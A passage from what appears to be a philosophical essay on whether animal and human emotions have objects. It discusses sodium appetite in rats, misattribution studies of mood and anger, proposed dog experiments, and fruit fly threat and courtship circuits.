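Here κ stands for the effect of the animal's current state. During training κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the rat responds according to what it has learned. Suppose the salt lever's learned value is −2 and lack of sodium raises κ to 100. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, and adding this to −2 gives an attraction of about 2.6, so the rat approaches the lever with no new learning. The increase in κ must apply only to salt, because otherwise the third lever should have become attractive too.

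The rats' response was specific to salt, but not necessarily to that lever. Only one lever signalled salt, so the experiment cannot show whether a second one would have attracted them just as much. It probably would have, since *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* reports that rats short of sodium also seek out a bitter or sour liquid that was once mixed with salt, even before they have tasted salt in that state. Shargel could therefore say that the appetite strengthened a general desire for salt and that memory directed the rats to the lever.

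The rats did evaluate the lever, at least in a thin sense, since they responded differently to the same lever because of how it bore on a need. But the evaluation had limits. Robinson and Berridge note that in some earlier studies, rats newly short of sodium failed to perform actions that would get them salt until they had tasted it in that state. A rat that had worked out that salt was now good for it should have performed those actions without tasting it first. A fairly simple calculation may also produce such effects. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* models how taste and need interact by giving an ordinary learning program a function that tracks how far the body is from its proper balance.

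Even so, the experiment does not show that the appetite itself results from an evaluation. The injections produced the appetite overnight, before the lever appeared, and the appetite then affected how the rats evaluated the lever. Brain measurements from separate rats fit this order. Lack of sodium alone somewhat raised activity in regions involved in reward, and lack of sodium together with the salt lever raised it much more.

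Appraisal theorists can accommodate states like this appetite because they count needs among the concerns that a person evaluates events against. A drive supplies such a concern, and an emotion is a response to how something affects a concern. This version of the third answer allows hunger to depend on mealtimes and smells as well as on need. It also implies that the rats' sudden attraction to the lever was more like an emotion than their appetite was. That seems plausible, since excitement at the sight of something one badly needs is a fairly ordinary emotion.

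### Can hunger be unfitting?

If drives supply concerns but do not evaluate anything, they should not be able to misjudge things the way emotions can. Na'aman notes in *What Is Evaluable for Fit?* that philosophers usually treat it as a truism that hunger and tiredness cannot be rational or irrational, and that T. M. Scanlon, for one, contrasts hunger with belief.

If a hiker mistakes a coiled hose for a snake and is terrified, his fear is unfitting because the hose is not dangerous. Now suppose a patient starts taking an antipsychotic that raises ghrelin and is ravenous an hour after a large dinner. Matthen counts this as real hunger, and something has clearly gone wrong. But unlike the hiker, the patient need not be mistaken about the object of his state, since the food he craves is as nourishing as it was before.

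Prinz could reply that if hunger has the function of detecting a lack of energy, the patient's hunger is a false alarm, much like sadness brought on by alcohol. Matthen would answer that hunger has no single fact to detect, because many different circumstances properly cause it, and so it can come at the wrong time without being false. Even if Prinz is right, the error is about the patient's energy reserves, not the leftovers.

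The rats that nibbled the metal lever were short of sodium, so their appetite for salt matched their need. Their mistake was in being attracted to the lever, which contains no salt. This is another reason to think that the attraction is more like an emotion than the appetite is.

Na'aman thinks the truism is too sweeping. A racing heart is neither justified nor unjustified in someone who has just run for a bus. In someone facing a bear, though, it seems as justified as the fear, and in someone facing a mouse it would seem unjustified. He says the same of the loss of appetite that comes with grief. But in these cases the bodily state is fitting because it is part of an emotion, so they don't show that ordinary hunger can be fitting.

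Mason argues in *Dimensions of Emotional Fit* that an emotion's fit depends partly on how it motivates people. If fit depended only on motivation, the patient's hunger might be unfitting because it leads to pointless eating. But Mason also requires emotions to represent their objects accurately, and hunger may not represent any object.

### Where appraisal does better

Appraisal separates emotions from drives better than having an object does, as long as the appraisal must cause the state and involve more than an automatic link. Hunger caused by a false belief about the last meal is still a hard case, because the belief is about an event, affects the state, and can be wrong. One could reply that the belief only helps to estimate how much food the body needs, but a sceptic could fairly ask why estimating a need is not a kind of appraisal.

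Finding an appraisal behind an animal's state does not rule out a mood, because a series of appraisals can leave someone gloomy. Finding a particular object would count strongly against a mood, but Adolphs uses the object to exclude drives, where it is less reliable. To check that an animal's distress is not just a drive, researchers would do better to change what an event means to the animal while keeping its bodily needs the same, as the sheep researchers did by letting some animals control the air blower.

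## How can one test whether an emotion is about something, and do human emotions pass?

Shargel claims that neither hunger nor fear has an object. The claim about fear is much more surprising, because a man who backs away from a spider certainly seems to be afraid of it. In *Emotions Without Objects*, Shargel argues that this appearance is misleading, using evidence from experiments rather than introspection. He therefore needs a way to tell what a mental state is about without relying on the person's own report. Such a test might also work on animals, which makes it useful even to someone who rejects his conclusion.

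### A criterion based on effects

According to Shargel, a state is about a particular thing only if it influences thought or behaviour in ways specific to that thing. It isn't enough that the thing caused the state. Suppose Sam believes that there is a pen on her desk. Seeing the pen caused the belief, but the belief is about a pen because of how it guides her when she wants a pen. If it guided her in the same way when she wanted a pencil, we would have no reason to say that she believed there was a pen there and not just something to write with.

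If fear of a bear works like Sam's belief, it should have *object-specific effects*, meaning that it should change how a person deals with that bear more than how they deal with other things that look equally dangerous. Shargel thinks emotions have only *type-wide effects*. On his view, fear makes anything that looks dangerous seem more dangerous, and anger makes anything that looks offensive seem more offensive, whatever set the emotion off.

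Type-wide effects do not rule out every kind of content. Shargel leaves open whether fear is directed at danger in general or at nothing at all. Fear could still have danger as its formal object, as Prinz thinks, without having a particular object, such as a bear. Emotions would be like moods in this respect.

Some philosophers would object that the way an emotion feels, or the fact that it can be fitting, already shows that it has an object. Shargel replies that if natural selection gave us the capacity for states about things, that capacity should affect behaviour. He also accepts effects on other mental states as evidence, though he expects some of them to show in behaviour eventually. This seems fair, since it would be strange if someone's fear were about a bear and yet never affected how they treated that bear in particular.

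### Rainy days and life satisfaction

The experiments behind Shargel's argument grew out of research on moods. The psychologists Gerald Clore and Donn Byrne had held that people come to like whoever is around when they feel good, even if that person did not cause the feeling. Clore began to wonder why, if this were true, people do not all fall in love with the person who hands out their pay. In *Mood as Information*, Schwarz and Clore (2003) look back on the idea they developed instead, that people often judge a thing by asking themselves how they feel about it. People can then mistake a feeling that came from somewhere else for a response to the thing they are judging, an error called *misattribution*.

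*Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983) reports two experiments. In one, 61 students sat in a small, soundproofed room and described a happy or sad event from their lives. The experimenters told some of them that the room tended to make people tense and depressed, others that it made people elated, and told the rest nothing. Students who described a sad event rated their lives as less satisfying, but not if they could blame the room for how they felt.

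In the other experiment, an interviewer phoned 84 people on sunny or rainy days. Feddersen, Metcalfe and Wooden (2012), in *Subjective Well-Being*, report that ratings of life satisfaction averaged 6.57 out of ten on sunny days and 4.86 on rainy ones. When the interviewer began by asking about the weather, people on rainy days no longer gave lower ratings.

The weather effect has not held up well. Feddersen and colleagues matched weather records to a large Australian survey that questions the same people repeatedly. They estimated a gap of only 0.32 points on an eleven-point scale between the best and worst weather in their data, compared with 1.71 points in the 1983 study. Simonsohn notes in *Rain & Happiness* (2015) that the 1983 gap is larger than the roughly 1.5-point gap between people who married in the past year and people who lost a spouse.

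Moods that experimenters induce also have much smaller effects than the early studies found. Lucas (2018), in *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being*, reports that those studies had an average of 11 people per condition and typically found differences of 1 to 2.5 standard deviations. Nine replications with five to ten times as many people found a difference of about 0.15 standard deviations. If mood barely changes people's ratings, it means little that the change disappears when they notice the weather. The general theory has lost its most famous demonstration, though Simonsohn rightly says that the failure does not refute it.

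Even a strong weather effect would have been evidence only about moods, and Shargel needs a study of emotions to show that emotions lack objects. Schwarz and Clore think emotions are harder to misattribute than moods, because a person is "in" a bad mood but angry "about" something. In their view, anger carries information about its source, and it affects unrelated judgements mainly after it has faded into irritability.

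### Angry people and rude drivers

DeSteno, Petty and colleagues (2000), in *Beyond Valence in the Perception of Likelihood*, ran four studies of how feelings affect people's estimates of likelihood. In the fourth, participants described events that had made them very angry, sad or happy, filled in a questionnaire to check whether they now felt that emotion, and then estimated how common various things were. For example, they estimated how many of 20,000 drivers on American highways that day would have another driver cut sharply in front of them, and how many of the 50,000 students at Ohio State University would lose someone close to them within a year. If emotions carry over to unrelated matters, anger should raise estimates of rude driving and sadness estimates of bereavement.

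The results depended on *need for cognition*, a personality measure of how willing people are to think hard. People with low scores gave higher estimates for events that matched their emotion, while people with high scores tended to give lower estimates for them.

An example with invented numbers shows why the opposite biases matter. Suppose a calm person would guess that 1,000 drivers get cut off. According to Schwarz and Clore's theory, an angry person treats the anger as evidence unless they realise it is irrelevant. If they then ignore it completely, they will say 1,000. If they ignore it only partly, they might say 1,100, but the theory doesn't predict an estimate below 1,000. DeSteno and colleagues proposed that anger automatically raises the estimate, say to 1,200, and that people then subtract whatever they think the anger added. Someone who makes no correction stays at 1,200, while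 someone more conscientious might subtract 300 and end up at 900, because people can't tell exactly how large the bias was.

Shargel concludes that anger's automatic influence does not depend on what the anger is supposed to be about. The participants knew that the events they had described had made them angry and had nothing to do with strangers' driving, but the anger affected their estimates anyway. Only the correction can limit anger's influence to the right object. Since correcting takes effort and can go wrong, Shargel treats it as a process separate from the emotion.

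This evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because the participants may no longer have been having an emotion when they made their estimates. They had first described a past event and filled in a questionnaire. Schwarz and Clore used almost the same method in the monkey room and called the result a mood. Shargel could reply that the effects were specific to anger or sadness rather than to feeling bad in general. But irritability and gloom are both unpleasant moods, and one would expect them to differ in the same way.

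Participants also made estimates only about unrelated events, never about the supposed object of their emotion. Someone who had described a dishonest landlord could have estimated how likely that landlord was to cheat a tenant again, and how likely another landlord with an equally bad record was to do so. Without such a comparison, the study could detect type-wide effects but not object-specific ones. Its results are equally consistent with anger being about nothing in particular and with anger at a landlord also making people touchier about everyone else.

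Type-wide effects are largely undisputed. Schwarz and Clore accept that specific emotions influence unrelated judgements until something shows that the feeling is irrelevant. The evidence for the opposite bias among people who think hard is weaker. It comes from a difference between personality groups in a single study, done when, according to Lucas, small samples and flexible analyses were common in social psychology.

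### Taking it out on somebody else

Anger also spreads from one person to another outside the laboratory. *Too Calloused To Care* (2015) calls aggression *direct* when the victim provoked it and *displaced* when the victim did nothing wrong. It cites a meta-analysis that found displaced aggression to be a robust phenomenon, and notes that baboons show it too.

Displaced aggression could be evidence that anger has a preferred target. It also looks like support for Shargel, since it would be odd for a man to shout at his children if his anger were really about his boss. But *Too Calloused To Care* says that displacement typically happens when something stops a person from retaliating against whoever provoked them. Lagios, Restubog and colleagues, in *Disrupting the Chain of Displaced Aggression*, likewise describe the new victim as a substitute for the original target. If angry people had no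 preferred target, they would not need an obstacle before they turned on someone else.

Shargel explains the preference differently, as a result of self-control rather than anger. Suppose Susan argues with Janet and then meets Sue, who says something mildly obnoxious. Susan's anger makes the remark sound worse than it is. But she knows that people look like jerks when they let their anger at one person affect how they treat others, so she holds back with Sue but not with Janet.

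Since self-control takes effort, one could test this explanation by giving Susan a demanding task while Sue and Janet make equally obnoxious remarks. If Shargel is right, Susan should then be about as hostile to Sue as to Janet. If her anger is about Janet, she should still be more hostile to Janet, though that difference might come from her belief that Janet deserves it rather than from her anger.

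### Two processes or three?

Shargel argues mainly that his theory is simpler. Both sides need a process with type-wide effects and a correction process to explain misattribution. Those who hold that emotions have objects also need a third process, with object-specific effects, and Shargel says it explains nothing the other two cannot.

He therefore has to explain why emotions seem to have objects. When people say they are afraid of spiders, they usually mean that spiders tend to frighten them. That tendency can be selective even if the fear it produces is not. And if a large spider is the only dangerous-looking thing in a room, even an unselective fear will show only in the person's response to the spider.

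Shargel also thinks that type-wide effects make biological sense. The bodily changes in anger make every aggressive action more effective, not only an attack on one person, so it is useful for anger to make us readier for aggression in general. This is part of his answer to Deonna and Scherer, who ask why a mechanism that helps organisms cope with important events should be so easy to disturb. However, some bodily responses in anger, such as glaring, are directed at something, even though others, such as a racing heart, are not.

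The best reply to Shargel is that emotions affect both how people treat the object of the emotion and how they treat others. Susan's anger at Janet changes how she deals with Janet in particular, but it also affects how she treats Sue, either as a side effect or through an accompanying mood. Mendelovici says much the same about a fear of a dog that seems to spread to a ringing phone. Shargel concedes that this reply is hard to refute decisively, since it is hard to prove that an effect does not exist. He says he aims to make his opponents argue that emotions have objects instead of assuming it.

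He achieves that aim, but his theory is less simple than it seems. To correct for her anger, Susan has to keep track of its source, her argument with Janet, so even on his account something in her links the feeling to a particular person. An appraisal theorist already counts several components as parts of an emotion and could add this link to them. The two sides would then disagree mostly about how much the word "anger" should cover. They would also disagree about whether the link has any effect before the effortful correction begins. The human studies have not settled that, because they show that emotions can have type-wide effects but don't rule out object-specific ones.

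Animals could provide a better test. If correction takes deliberate effort, flies and probably rats can do little of it. Shargel should therefore expect their emotions to affect their responses to everything of one kind, and he would find it hard to explain an object-specific effect.

Russell (2003), in *Core Affect and the Psychological Construction of Emotion*, agrees with Shargel that the basic feeling has no object. He calls this feeling *core affect*, which is feeling good or bad, energised or enervated. It has many causes, none of which people can access directly. They can experience it as free-floating, which is a mood, or attribute it to some cause, which begins an emotional episode. Russell therefore thinks attribution helps to start an emotion, whereas Shargel thinks it only helps people to correct one afterwards. If Russell is right, a bee that had core affect but could not attribute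 it to anything would have moods but no emotional episodes. His view also suggests that an emotion's object could change while the feeling stayed the same.

### Why tracking a target is not enough

A heat-seeking missile follows one aircraft, turns when the aircraft turns and ignores the ground. Its behaviour is specific to an object, but nobody thinks it is angry with the aircraft. An engineer could turn up a setting to make the missile steer harder, but that setting would not be about the aircraft. Shargel thinks fear works like this setting. In his view, when a person fears a spider, perception, belief and desire pick out the spider, and fear only makes the person respond more strongly.

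To test whether an animal's emotion does more than this, an experimenter needs independent evidence that the animal is in an affective state, such as lasting changes in heart rate and several kinds of behaviour. The experimenter must then vary the state and check whether the animal's response to the object changes more than its response to a matched alternative. Suppose a dog is afraid of a vacuum cleaner but, when calm, is equally wary of the vacuum cleaner and a leaf blower. The distances below are invented.

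| Distance the dog keeps | Calm | Frightened by the vacuum cleaner |
|---|---|---|
| From the vacuum cleaner | 2 m | 5 m |
| From the leaf blower | 2 m | 3 m |

When frightened, the dog stays an extra metre away from the leaf blower, which is the type-wide effect. Subtracting that metre from the extra distance it keeps from the vacuum cleaner gives the object-specific effect:

object-specific effect = (5 − 2) − (3 − 2) = 2 metres

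If fear only made the dog respond more strongly to danger, both distances should grow by the same amount and the result should be 0. The dog must be equally wary of both machines to begin with. Otherwise, a general increase in its response could look like an effect specific to one machine, just as turning up the setting on a missile already following one aircraft would change only its pursuit of that aircraft.

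### Choosing between the object and a match

The simplest nonverbal test is to let the animal choose between the supposed object and the matched alternative. Both must have the same history with the animal. If the vacuum cleaner has frightened the dog fifty times and the leaf blower only once, the dog will avoid the vacuum cleaner even on a calm day. That avoidance would show only a selective tendency, which Shargel accepts.

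The experimenter should therefore let both machines frighten the dog equally often over several weeks. On the day of the test, only one of them goes off. A few minutes later, both stand silent at opposite ends of a room, and the dog can lie down wherever it likes. The leaf blower should go off for half of the dogs and the other machine for the rest, in case one machine looks more frightening.

A simple stimulus-response device could seem to pass the test by moving away from whichever machine was larger, nearer or still smelled of a hot motor. It could also seem to pass if its sensor became temporarily more sensitive to whatever last triggered it. To rule this out, the experimenter could calm the dog by means unrelated to either machine, such as a drug or its owner's company. If the fear is about one machine, the dog's preference for the other should shrink along with the remaining signs of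 fear and disappear by the next day. The owner's company would probably not affect a sensitised sensor, and a learned association would remain the next day.

This is the most direct test of Shargel's view. If the dog's preference rises and falls with its fear, fear does more than strengthen the dog's responses to danger in general.

### When the object is out of sight

If the dog is afraid of the vacuum cleaner, its fear should still be about the vacuum cleaner after its owner has put it away. The dog might avoid the room where the vacuum cleaner is now, or watch the door to that room rather than the door with the leaf blower behind it.

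Continued agitation is not enough, since a clockwork toy also keeps running after someone lets go of it. A device can also keep its direction without representing anything hidden. A missile, for example, could hold its last course when it can no longer detect an aircraft. The door may also have become frightening in itself because the machine has so often come out of it.

The experimenter can address these problems by moving the object. The dog watches its owner carry the vacuum cleaner from the left-hand room to the right-hand one and close both doors. The owner then turns the dog around a few times and lets it go. If the dog avoids the right-hand room, neither its earlier heading nor its history with the left-hand door can explain why. But a calm dog may also remember where the vacuum cleaner is, so this shows only that the dog's memory is about the vacuum cleaner. To show that its fear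 is too, the experimenter has to compare frightened dogs with calm ones, and the vacuum cleaner with a leaf blower moved in the same way.

### Changing what the object is worth

In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) restate their 1990 criteria for deciding whether an animal's action is intentional, meaning that it depends on mental states that are about something. They require experimental evidence that the action results from a rational combination of a belief that it leads to some outcome and a desire for that outcome. An experimenter can test for this by changing what the action leads to, or how much the animal values the outcome, and seeing whether the action changes to match.

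They illustrate failure with a pigeon. The bird had learned that a small visual signal meant food, and it pecked at the signal whenever it appeared. The experimenters then arranged for each peck to cancel the food. The pigeon gradually stopped pecking, which brought the food back. The signal then meant food again, and the pigeon resumed pecking. It completed two of these cycles in 40 trials. If it had pecked because it believed that pecking brought food, getting food without pecking should not have made it start again.

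*Revaluation* means changing what an outcome is worth without retraining the response. It could help to show whether a squeaky cupboard door frightens a dog in its own right or because the vacuum cleaner is inside. Suppose the dog has learned to push the living-room door shut when it hears the squeak, which keeps the vacuum cleaner out, and to push another door shut when a rattling latch signals the leaf blower. The owner then spends several afternoons in the garden feeding the dog sausage beside the silent vacuum cleaner, with no squeak. If the dog's response to the squeak depends on what it expects from the vacuum cleaner, it should now leave the living-room door open when it hears the squeak, but still shut the other door when the latch rattles. Researchers have used revaluation to study fear in rats.

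A device that only links the squeak to pushing the door would keep pushing, so it would fail a strict version of this test. But it could seem to pass a careless version. Over many trials, it could learn that an open door now leads to nothing bad. If the squeak also sounds in the garden, the sausage could weaken the response to the squeak directly. The sausage might also make a real dog less fearful in general, so the test needs the latch as a comparison.

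Animals can also fail the test because they lack a relevant experience. Heyes and Dickinson describe rats that went from hungry to thirsty and changed their behaviour towards sugar water and food pellets only if they had already consumed both while thirsty. An experimenter who didn't know this might conclude that the rats' actions had nothing to do with what they wanted. Similarly, the dog might need to discover indoors that the vacuum cleaner has become harmless.

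The criteria may also be too strict for emotions because they apply only to actions that an animal performs for their results, and much emotional behaviour, such as freezing or startling, is not performed for its results. The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that behaviour could be a sign of intentional states without meeting the criteria. Heyes and Dickinson asked in reply how anyone could tell such behaviour apart from the effects of states that are about nothing. This is a good question, but an animal that freezes and fails their test may still be afraid of something.

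An animal that passes may not be reasoning, either. de Wit and Dickinson (2009), in *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour*, argue that learned associations between actions and outcomes can account for decisions that seem to involve beliefs and desires. These associations still include some representation of the outcome, so they are more than a link between a stimulus and a response. But a hungry rat that works less for a food after eating its fill would pass for the same reason. The test is therefore evidence about fear only if the other signs of fear at the squeak diminish as well.

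### Exposing a decoy

The remaining test adapts the misattribution experiments. A loud roar from a loudspeaker hidden behind a curtain frightens a dog while a vacuum cleaner stands in plain view, and the dog backs away from the vacuum cleaner. The experimenter then opens the curtain and shows the dog that the roar came from the loudspeaker. If the dog's fear was about the thing that roared, it should start avoiding the loudspeaker instead of the vacuum cleaner. Russell's view would predict this change in the direction of the fear, with no change in its intensity.

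A missile could seem to do the same. A burning flare can draw it away from an aircraft, and when the flare goes out it may pick up the aircraft again without having detected any mistake. The dog might turn its attention to the newest thing in the room, or, if the loudspeaker roars again once the curtain is open, it could learn to fear the loudspeaker from scratch. The experimenter should therefore reveal the source without another roar, perhaps by letting the dog explore both objects on an earlier day and learn which one makes that noise. Other dogs should see the same curtain open on a loudspeaker that they know to be silent. If the fear is about the source of the roar, only the dogs that know the loudspeaker can roar will change direction, and they will do so at once.

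Correcting a mistake about a cause may require reasoning that many animals lack. Bowers and Timberlake (2018), in *Causal reasoning in rats' behaviour systems*, discuss experiments that tried to teach rats that one stimulus causes both a second stimulus and food. A rat that produces the second stimulus itself should no longer take it as a sign of food, just as a person who blames the weather for a bad mood no longer takes the mood as a sign of a bad life. If the rat then visits the feeder less, it may have made this inference, or producing the stimulus may have kept it busy. Savanah, in *Can Rats Reason?*, points out that inferential reasoning would imply that rats have concepts. Many philosophers think an emotion can have an object without concepts, so an animal that fails to correct its mistake might still be afraid of something.

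People fail this test too, as when the visitor still fears the transparent platform after judging it safe. In the study by DeSteno and colleagues, the people least willing to think hard did not correct for their feelings even though they knew the source. An animal that keeps avoiding the vacuum cleaner after seeing the loudspeaker may have a fear with no object or a fear directed at the wrong object.

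## Do flies' emotion-like states have objects?

Some experiments on fruit flies come close to the imaginary tests on the dog. Flies are even better suited to such tests than dogs, because researchers can switch small groups of neurons on or off and see which responses change. Researchers have found several states that begin with a clear trigger, outlast it by seconds or minutes, and alter how the fly responds to what it sees. It is less clear whether any of these states is about its trigger, or about anything else.

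### A shadow overhead

In *Behavioral Responses to a Repetitive Visual Threat Stimulus Express a Persistent State* (2015), Gibson, Gonzalez and colleagues tested whether a fly's response to a passing shadow is just a reflex or expresses an emotion state. Working in Anderson's laboratory, they used the four primitives as a checklist. They shut flies in an arena and repeatedly moved a dark paddle over it to imitate a predator. According to Vice, the arena measured 30 millimetres and about ten shadows passed in about five minutes.

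The flies ran faster, hopped more and occasionally froze. A film Caltech released with the study shows one fly jumping, standing motionless for about five seconds and then suddenly escaping. Running and hopping increased when there were more passes and when the passes came closer together, which supports scalability. In a summary for a Harvard science site, Thornquist reports that flies kept running or hopping for 10 to 20 seconds after the threat had gone, which supports persistence. He adds that only a small fraction of flies hopped and that a stronger stimulus increased movement by a fairly small amount.

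The shadow drove starved flies off a patch of food, and they were reluctant to return for nearly a minute. The more shadows it had taken to disperse them, the longer they stayed away. Gibson and colleagues infer negative valence because the flies left food while hungry, and generalization because the shadow affected feeding as well as walking.

The team reproduced these responses with a model in which an internal state acts as a *leaky integrator*, like a bucket with a hole in it. Each shadow adds water, and the level falls between shadows. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each shadow adds 1 and the level halves every ten seconds. Three shadows ten seconds apart raise the level to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75. Three shadows one second apart raise it to about 2.8. If the fly returns to its food when the level drops below 0.5, it waits about 18 seconds after the last shadow in the first case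 and 25 in the second.

This level is a single number, like the running total in models of mood. It reflects how much threat there has been lately, but not that the threat was a shadow. The fly's state could still have an object, because a model needs only enough detail to fit the measurements, and these measurements would have been the same either way. A fly might stay off the food because it feared the shadow would come back, because it was too agitated to settle, or because it had become afraid of the food patch, where it had encountered the shadow.

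To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to follow the shadows with a different threat, such as a puff of air, and see whether the flies had become more sensitive to shadows in particular or to everything. According to Caltech's account, the flies also showed "trans-situationality", which means reacting in the same fearful way to an unrelated stimulus, as when someone who has heard a gunshot jumps at a car backfiring. But all its examples from the flies involve the paddle. In Science 2.0's *When fruit flies respond to the threat of an overhead shadow*, Gibson says it is much harder to establish whether fleeing flies are afraid "of that stimulus".

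*Altered reactivity to threatening stimuli in Drosophila models of Parkinson's disease* describes a newer version of the test, which puts each fly in its own tunnel and shows it 40 shadows at unpredictable intervals. This gives a separate record for each fly, but the only threat is still a shadow.

### Jumpy about everything?

*Threat gates visual aversion via theta activity in Tachykinergic neurons* comes closer to answering this question. After a mechanical threat, flies avoided a visual object they otherwise treated as neutral. The effect depended on a cluster of neurons that release tachykinin, the signalling molecule also involved in flies' aggression.

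The object had done nothing to the flies, so the obvious explanation is that the threat made things they saw more alarming in general. But the flies may have taken the object for the source of the threat, just as the dog might back away from a vacuum cleaner when the roar came from a hidden loudspeaker. Introducing a second object only after the threat would help to decide between these explanations. If the flies took the first object for the source, they should avoid it more than the second.

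Other experiments suggest a state with no object. In *Behavioural and neurogenetic evidence for emotion primitives in the fruit fly Drosophila*, Lueningschroer-Wang, Derksen and colleagues (2025) filmed one male at a time for ten minutes in a round arena a centimetre across. They measured how much he walked and how closely he kept to the wall. Researchers usually treat staying near the wall as a sign of anxiety in rodents. Isolation, starvation, loss of sleep and rejection by mated females all made males keep closer to the wall. A day of company, food, sleep or mating generally moved them back towards their earlier behaviour.

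Hunger and rejection have little in common except that both are bad for the fly, yet they shifted behaviour in the same direction while the fly was alone in the arena. One would expect this of a mood, but in the starved flies it could also be a drive, since starvation is known to make flies hyperactive. Wall-following is ambiguous too, because a fly may partly be exploring the boundary. The researchers conclude that flies share core building blocks of emotion with vertebrates. They may be right, but the test does not distinguish emotions from drives, because starvation can also produce a positive result.

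### The switch in a courting male

Courtship shows much more clearly how a lasting state combines with a target in the fly's brain. A male fly that isn't aroused behaves as if he cannot see a female. Once aroused, he may chase her for more than 20 metres, singing to her by vibrating his wings. A cluster of about 20 neurons, called P1, triggers the change.

Rockefeller University's *Identifying the spark of desire in fruit flies* describes a 2021 study of this change by Tom Hindmarsh Sten, Vanessa Ruta and colleagues. They tethered a male to a foam ball floating on air and projected a moving dot onto a curved screen around him. He ignored the dot when it only went back and forth, but when it moved nearer and further away, as a female would, his P1 neurons became active and he ran towards it, flapping his wings.

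P1 activity raises the *gain* (amplification) of the visual neurons that track a moving target. Schretter, Hindmarsh Sten and colleagues (2024) worked out part of the mechanism in *Social state gates vision using three circuit mechanisms in Drosophila*. The visual neurons, called LC10a, respond to small moving objects and send signals into the central brain. In a male that is not courting, neurons called TuTuA_2 appear to suppress these signals. When he starts to court, TuTuA_2 activity falls, so the LC10a signals can reach the circuits that steer him, and he turns as the target turns. The same switch seems to work in females, where it depends on a different social state.

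Suppose a male fly sees two equally attractive dots, each producing a visual signal of 2, and his response to each is the signal multiplied by a gain. If arousal raises the gain from 0 to 3, his response to each dot rises from 0 to 6, and he still has no reason to prefer one. If the signals had been 3 and 2, the same rise in gain would have increased the difference between his responses from 0 to 3, which an experimenter could easily mistake for an object-specific effect.

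P1 arousal is therefore about as close to Shargel's account of fear as a real circuit could be. Vision picks out the target, and P1 controls how strongly the male responds to it. P1 raises the gain of LC10a neurons but not of the related LC10c neurons, so its effect is specific to a kind of target, but not to a particular female.

The target also depends heavily on what is available. Males will chase inanimate objects when researchers activate their P1 neurons. In *P1 interneurons promote a persistent internal state that enhances inter-male aggression*, Hoopfer, Jung and colleagues (2015) found that activating 8 to 10 of these neurons also made males fight other males, and that the resulting state could last for minutes. Fighting required less activation than courtship song did.

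The cause of arousal can also differ from its target. *Ecological cues orchestrate concerted courtship in a Drosophila host specialist* reports that the smell of vinegar, a food odour, promotes courtship in males of a related species, *Drosophila erecta*, although the males direct that courtship at the female. Activating their P1 neurons caused only brief bouts of courtship without the smell but sustained courtship with it. Caltech describes a similar mismatch, in which meeting females makes male flies more aggressive towards other males, through neurons that stay active for several minutes. If such states are emotions, these results count against Adolphs's view that an emotion's object is its cause. However, sexual arousal may well be a drive rather than an emotion.

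An appraisal theorist who counts several components as parts of an emotion might object that P1 is only part of the state. If the visual signal is included, the whole state would be directed at a particular female. Vision supplies enough detail for that. *Visual recognition of the anteroposterior female body axis drives spatial elements* (2026) shows that courting males can use visual cues to tell a female's front from her back. But on this view, a missile with an adjustable setting would also have a directed state. The objection needs evidence that arousal stays directed at one target when an equally good one is present.

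*Strain variation identifies a neural substrate for behavioral evolution in Drosophila* comes close to providing such evidence. While a tethered male was chasing a dot, the researchers briefly activated neurons called mAL, which inhibit P1. He stopped chasing the dot, though it was still in view, and resumed as soon as the activation ended. But he had nothing else to chase, because the screen showed only one dot. The researchers could have used two equally attractive dots to see whether he went back to the same one.

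In normal courtship, mAL neurons respond to pheromones. A male repeatedly tastes a possible partner and continues or gives up depending on the taste. This is a sort of evaluation, and it is about the fly he is tasting. But it could consist of an unlearned link between a taste and a few inhibitory neurons, which would be an appraisal only in the broadest sense.

### Courting under a shadow

Cazalé-Debat, Scheunemann and colleagues (2024), in *Mating proximity blinds threat perception*, tested how courtship changes a male fly's response to the shadow. They put a male in a small chamber with an immobile female and swung a paddle five centimetres above it nine times in 30 seconds. Males that had been courting for seven seconds stopped and either ran away or froze. The shadow had less effect after two minutes of courtship and still less after four. Males that were copulating ignored it.

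The researchers traced the early response to visual neurons called LC16, which detect the shadow. In their model, these neurons excite a cluster of serotonin neurons through an intermediate neuron. The serotonin then inhibits P1 and another group of neurons needed for song, and the male stops courting.

Silencing LC16 made males keep courting under the shadow, but they still reacted to a loud sound that shook the chamber. Silencing a group of serotonin neurons that included the cluster made them keep courting through both threats. A shadow and a vibration therefore seem to have much the same effect at that stage of the circuit, and the researchers suggest that these neurons may be "general effectors of threat responses". This is what one would expect of a state that registered danger without recording what was dangerous, though another part of the brain could still keep that record.

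Late in courtship, the male stops responding to the shadow because of dopamine. As he gets closer to mating, he bends his abdomen towards the female more often, and sensory feedback from these movements gradually raises the activity of about seven dopamine neurons on each side of his brain. These neurons release dopamine onto the endings of the LC16 neurons, where it acts on a receptor called Dop2R and reduces the LC16 neurons' output. When the researchers immobilised the abdomen, the dopamine neurons' activity no longer rose, and the LC16 neurons responded to the shadow even late in courtship. Males with less of the receptor in their LC16 neurons also interrupted late courtship when the shadow came.

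Cazalé-Debat and colleagues interpret the rising dopamine as a measure of how close the male is to his goal. If so, it might be about mating with this female. Two results support that: the activity fell when the researchers moved the female away, and it did not rise when the male's companion was another male. However, it did rise in males that were alone when the researchers made them bend their abdomens by stimulating other neurons. Prinz could call this a false alarm in a system whose function is to detect that mating is near. That would give the state something like a formal object, but no evidence suggests that the state would distinguish between two females the male had courted equally.

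Dopamine seems to weaken the male's sensory signal of the shadow rather than change his evaluation of it, so he hardly has anything to evaluate. The experiment still resembles a case of appraisal, because his response to the same shadow depends on how much he stands to lose by running away. The filter isn't perfect, since activating the same dopamine neurons in solitary males did not stop them from responding to the threat. The lambs are better evidence of appraisal than these flies because they still noticed the falling object after seeing a warning light.

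### A stripe that is no longer there

A fly's fear can be about a threat that is gone only if the fly can keep track of something it cannot see. In 2008, Neuser and colleagues showed that walking flies can resume their course to a landmark that has vanished.

*Quantification of Visual Fixation Behavior and Spatial Orientation Memory in Drosophila melanogaster* describes a similar task. A fly walks on a platform with a dark stripe displayed at either end. The stripes attract flies without training, and after 60 to 80 seconds the flies usually settle into walking back and forth between them. As the fly crosses the middle, the experimenters switch off both stripes and record where it goes.

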